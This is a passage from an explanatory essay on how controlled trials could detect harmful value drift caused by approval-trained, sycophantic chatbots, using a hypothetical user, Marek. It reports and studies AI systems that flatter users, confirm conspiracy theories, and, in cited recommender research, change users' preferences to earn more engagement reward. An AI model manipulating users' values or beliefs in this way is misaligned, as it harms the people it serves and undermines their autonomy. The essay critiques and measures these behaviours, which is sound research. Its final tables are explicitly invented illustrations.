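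Such systems often withhold results for very small groups because readers might recognise individuals. Withholding these results could hide the effects that matter most. If a chatbot singles out 2% of users, a group of 2,500 contains only 50 of them. Researchers should decide in advance which vulnerable groups to examine and recruit enough people from each.

Developers have a conflict of interest that privacy rules don't resolve. A company that profits from approval has reasons to hope that approval does no harm, and it decides which studies to run and which results to publish. Suppose developers run ten trials of a real effect, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. On average, two will miss it. If the companies publish only those two, the public evidence will suggest there is no effect, even if neither trial was flawed.

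Both company studies reported results that were uncomfortable for the companies, even though the companies controlled the data. But outsiders cannot tell what else the companies examined. The EU's new audits only partly solve this problem, because companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). It would be better for an independent body to assign participants to groups, keep the list of assignments, and publish the registered analysis whatever it finds. Vetted researchers could then request the results of the company's unpublished tests and check whether they agree with the published analysis.

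## How could a study show that a change was for the worse?

Suppose Marek, a surveyor with two small children, uses the approval-trained chatbot in a twelve-week trial. At the start he ranks care for the people close to him above achievement. After the washout he ranks achievement first, while the rankings of similar people who used the comparison version have changed much less. He now works most evenings, sees less of his children, and is glad of the change.

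Such a trial can show that the approval-trained version moved people like Marek towards achievement on average, but not that this made them worse off, because value drift is any change in values that builds up with exposure and outlasts it, and a good teacher can cause that too. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A developer who treated every detected change as damage would risk preventing legitimate ones.

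### Why Marek's approval is not enough

If asked whether he is better off, Marek will answer by the values he now holds. Because he now puts achievement first, he will probably be pleased that he does. He might have been equally pleased if the chatbot had instead led him to turn down a promotion for his family's sake, so his approval can't show which change was better.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem with beliefs. Most of the Claude users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had confirmed expressed continued belief and no regret. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that the more a system influences what people want, the less their use of it shows that it benefits them, and the more researchers need independent measures of well-being.

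Regret is more informative than approval. Marek's new values favour the change, so if he regrets it anyway, that is some evidence against it.

### Comparing a change with what would have happened anyway

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same problem in software that chooses what to show people online. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender rewarded for long-term engagement can increase its reward by changing what its users want.

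The researchers simulated users and scored each recommender by three sets of preferences: the ones users had at each moment, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if shown random items. The researchers call the changes that occur with random items "natural preference shifts".

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
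| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also rewarded for serving initial and natural preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst when judged by the other two sets of preferences. The researchers chose a setting in which changing preferences would increase engagement, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

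In a drift trial, the comparison arm shows what would have happened anyway. Researchers could also borrow the scoring method by describing Marek's new life to people in the comparison arm who started out like him and asking whether they would want it. Their answers would suggest how he might have judged it if he had used the other version. But Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the natural course only as a reason to investigate, since a change they had not listed as safe might still be harmless. For example, Marek might have neglected a real talent without the chatbot.

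### Why before-and-after preferences can't settle it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight rules for judging a system that changes the preferences it serves. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. Once he believes them, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more. Over three steps, the totals are:

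| Whose preferences count | Leave Bob alone | Show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction, either at each step or at the end, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Using his initial preferences as the standard protects him from this, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same rule would keep him one.

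All eight rules have flaws. Some permit influence most people would object to, while others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. The strictest test requires that every self the person could become would like the system at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between excessive caution and a moral judgment about which influence is acceptable.

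A better formula would not help, as another of their examples shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Her preferences have exactly the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would welcome the nudge and condemn the conspiracy theories. So Marek's questionnaires, however precise, can't show whether his case is more like Bob's or Diana's. Researchers need further information, which they could get by using four different standards.

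### The person's own earlier view

At baseline, researchers could give participants a list of about twenty possible changes, such as caring more about work or less about tradition, and ask which they would welcome and which they would regret. A long list helps hide the change the researchers expect. Researchers could also ask whether participants' answers depend on how the change comes about.

The best argument for this standard is that Marek gave his answer before the chatbot could influence it. If he said he would regret putting work before his children, researchers can count that change as a loss without imposing their own ideals on him. The question also lets him say directly how he wants to change, which people in the formal models can't do.

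The main weakness of this standard is that Marek's earlier view may have been mistaken. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences Charlie had at the start. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A change can also meet the standard and still make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Marek, too, might have said he would welcome more ambition, and then found himself exhausted and lonely.

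### The person's view once informed

At the debriefing, after Marek has learned which version of the chatbot he used and seen the flattery in his own conversations, researchers could also explain how people who used that version had changed compared with the other participants. They can't tell him how much of his own change the chatbot caused. They would then ask whether he wants to keep the change.

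An advantage of this standard is that Marek knows more when he judges than he did before. If he learns that the chatbot flattered him and still prefers his new life, his approval no longer depends on not knowing about the flattery. Some philosophers go further and say we should judge as a fully informed, impartial and calm observer would, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach that state.

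However, knowing about an influence may not remove it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a longer banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The warnings reduced trust in the chatbot (*d* = −0.11 to −0.18), but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The researchers had registered 0.15 as the smallest meaningful improvement. For willingness to repair, the confidence interval excludes an improvement that large with the longer banner, but reaches 0.17 with the plain one. For feeling right, the intervals reach 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains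 possible.

Marek's informed approval could therefore still result from the flattery. Passages from his own conversations might influence him more than a general banner, but they could also make him too critical. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who realised that their confidence was based on flattery, lost motivation and began to doubt their work. Marek might similarly reject a good change because he feels fooled.

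Researchers could ask participants again a month after the disclosure, when the shock has passed. They could also question a random half of participants just before the disclosure and the other half just after, to measure how much the disclosure itself changes the answers.

### The judgment of other people

Marek's wife, brother and colleagues knew him before the trial. Researchers can ask them whether he has changed and, separately, whether the change is for the worse, without telling them which version of the chatbot he used.

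Outside raters could read interviews with Marek from the start and end of the trial, with the dates removed and the order randomized. They would judge in which one he seems to live more in keeping with what matters to him. Because they wouldn't know which interview came first, they couldn't favour the earlier Marek just because he came first.

This standard is useful because the judges' values have not changed with Marek's, but they still judge by their own values and interests. His wife, who now puts the children to bed alone, may call the change bad even if his own life has improved. Her complaint is evidence of harm to her, which a study should record separately. His employer may be delighted for equally selfish reasons. Outside raters have no such stake, but they have to work out what he really values from only a few pages. If they all agree, that may only be because they share an idea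 of what a good father does.

### Reasons or flattery

Researchers can also examine how the change came about. Marek may have found good reasons to put his career first, or he may have responded to praise that the chatbot would have given to any choice.

This standard doesn't require researchers to decide whether career or family matters more. It also reflects a common view of autonomy. In *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions*, Colburn (2011) agrees with the philosopher Jon Elster that it is bad for people to unconsciously adjust their preferences to the options they have, because this undermines their autonomy. Flattery could similarly undermine Marek's autonomy if it led him to prize his career without noticing why.

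*ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social sycophancy, found that when a crowd of human judges had faulted a user, models cleared that user in 42% of cases on average. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test from the benchmark in which a model is given each side's account of the same conflict. If it judges both people to be in the right, its moral judgments are inconsistent.

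Researchers could adapt this test to Marek's conversations by keeping the facts the same but having the user lean towards part-time work. If the chatbot calls both choices brave, Marek could not have learned from its praise which was better.

Researchers should compare the chatbot's arguments as well as its praise. A chatbot that gives Marek five reasons to seek promotion and the other father five reasons to work less is selecting its arguments to please them. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, one-sided facts changed political opinions more than validation did, which suggests that this selection matters. Warmth alone should not count as flattery. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the benchmark's scores for single replies treat warmth as sycophancy, and notes that the paired test more directly targets approval that depends on who is asking.

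The main weakness of this standard is that a bad process can have a good result. Flattery might give a timid man the courage to take a job that suits him, and an honest argument might persuade him to take one that ruins his health. The test also examines the chatbot rather than Marek's thinking. He may have ignored the praise and been moved by one sound point, such as his family's dependence on a single insecure income.

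### When the standards disagree

In Marek's case, the researchers might find the following:

| Standard | Finding | Was the change for the worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier view | He said he would regret putting work before his children | Yes |
| Informed view | He reads his conversations and wants to keep the change | No |
| Other people | His wife deplores it, his brother welcomes it, and outside raters are split | Unclear |
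| How it came about | The chatbot praised a father who wanted to work less just as warmly | Probably |

More data would not necessarily resolve this, because each standard applies to a different question. Someone has to decide whether Marek's judgment in January should take precedence over his judgment in June, and trial results can't settle that.

A study can still report the results by every standard. For each one, researchers would count the people in each arm whose values changed for the worse, using definitions they had registered in advance. The comparison arm's share accounts for ordinary change and measurement error. With 2,000 people per arm, invented results might look like this:

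| Share of participants whose values changed and | Approval-trained | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| who had said they would regret the change | 9% | 6% | 3 points |
| who wanted to undo it once informed | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| whose friends judged it to be for the worse | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| whose chatbot had praised either choice | 14% | 3% | 11 points |
| who met all four conditions | 2% | 1% | 1 point |

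The 11-point difference is the least informative about harm. The approval-trained version was probably more sycophantic to begin with, so more of the people who changed while using it would have received indiscriminate praise even if the praise had no effect on them.

The last row resembles the strictest test in the formal work. A change that is worse by every standard is hard to defend, but few changes will qualify, so researchers who used only this test would underestimate the harm. They should also report outcomes that people with very different values care about, such as sleep, debt and depression.

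Readers could then apply their own standard. Someone who gives most weight to people's earlier views would conclude that the approval-trained version harmed about three more people in every hundred. Someone who trusts informed approval would find no clear harm, because the difference between 5% and 4% could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size.
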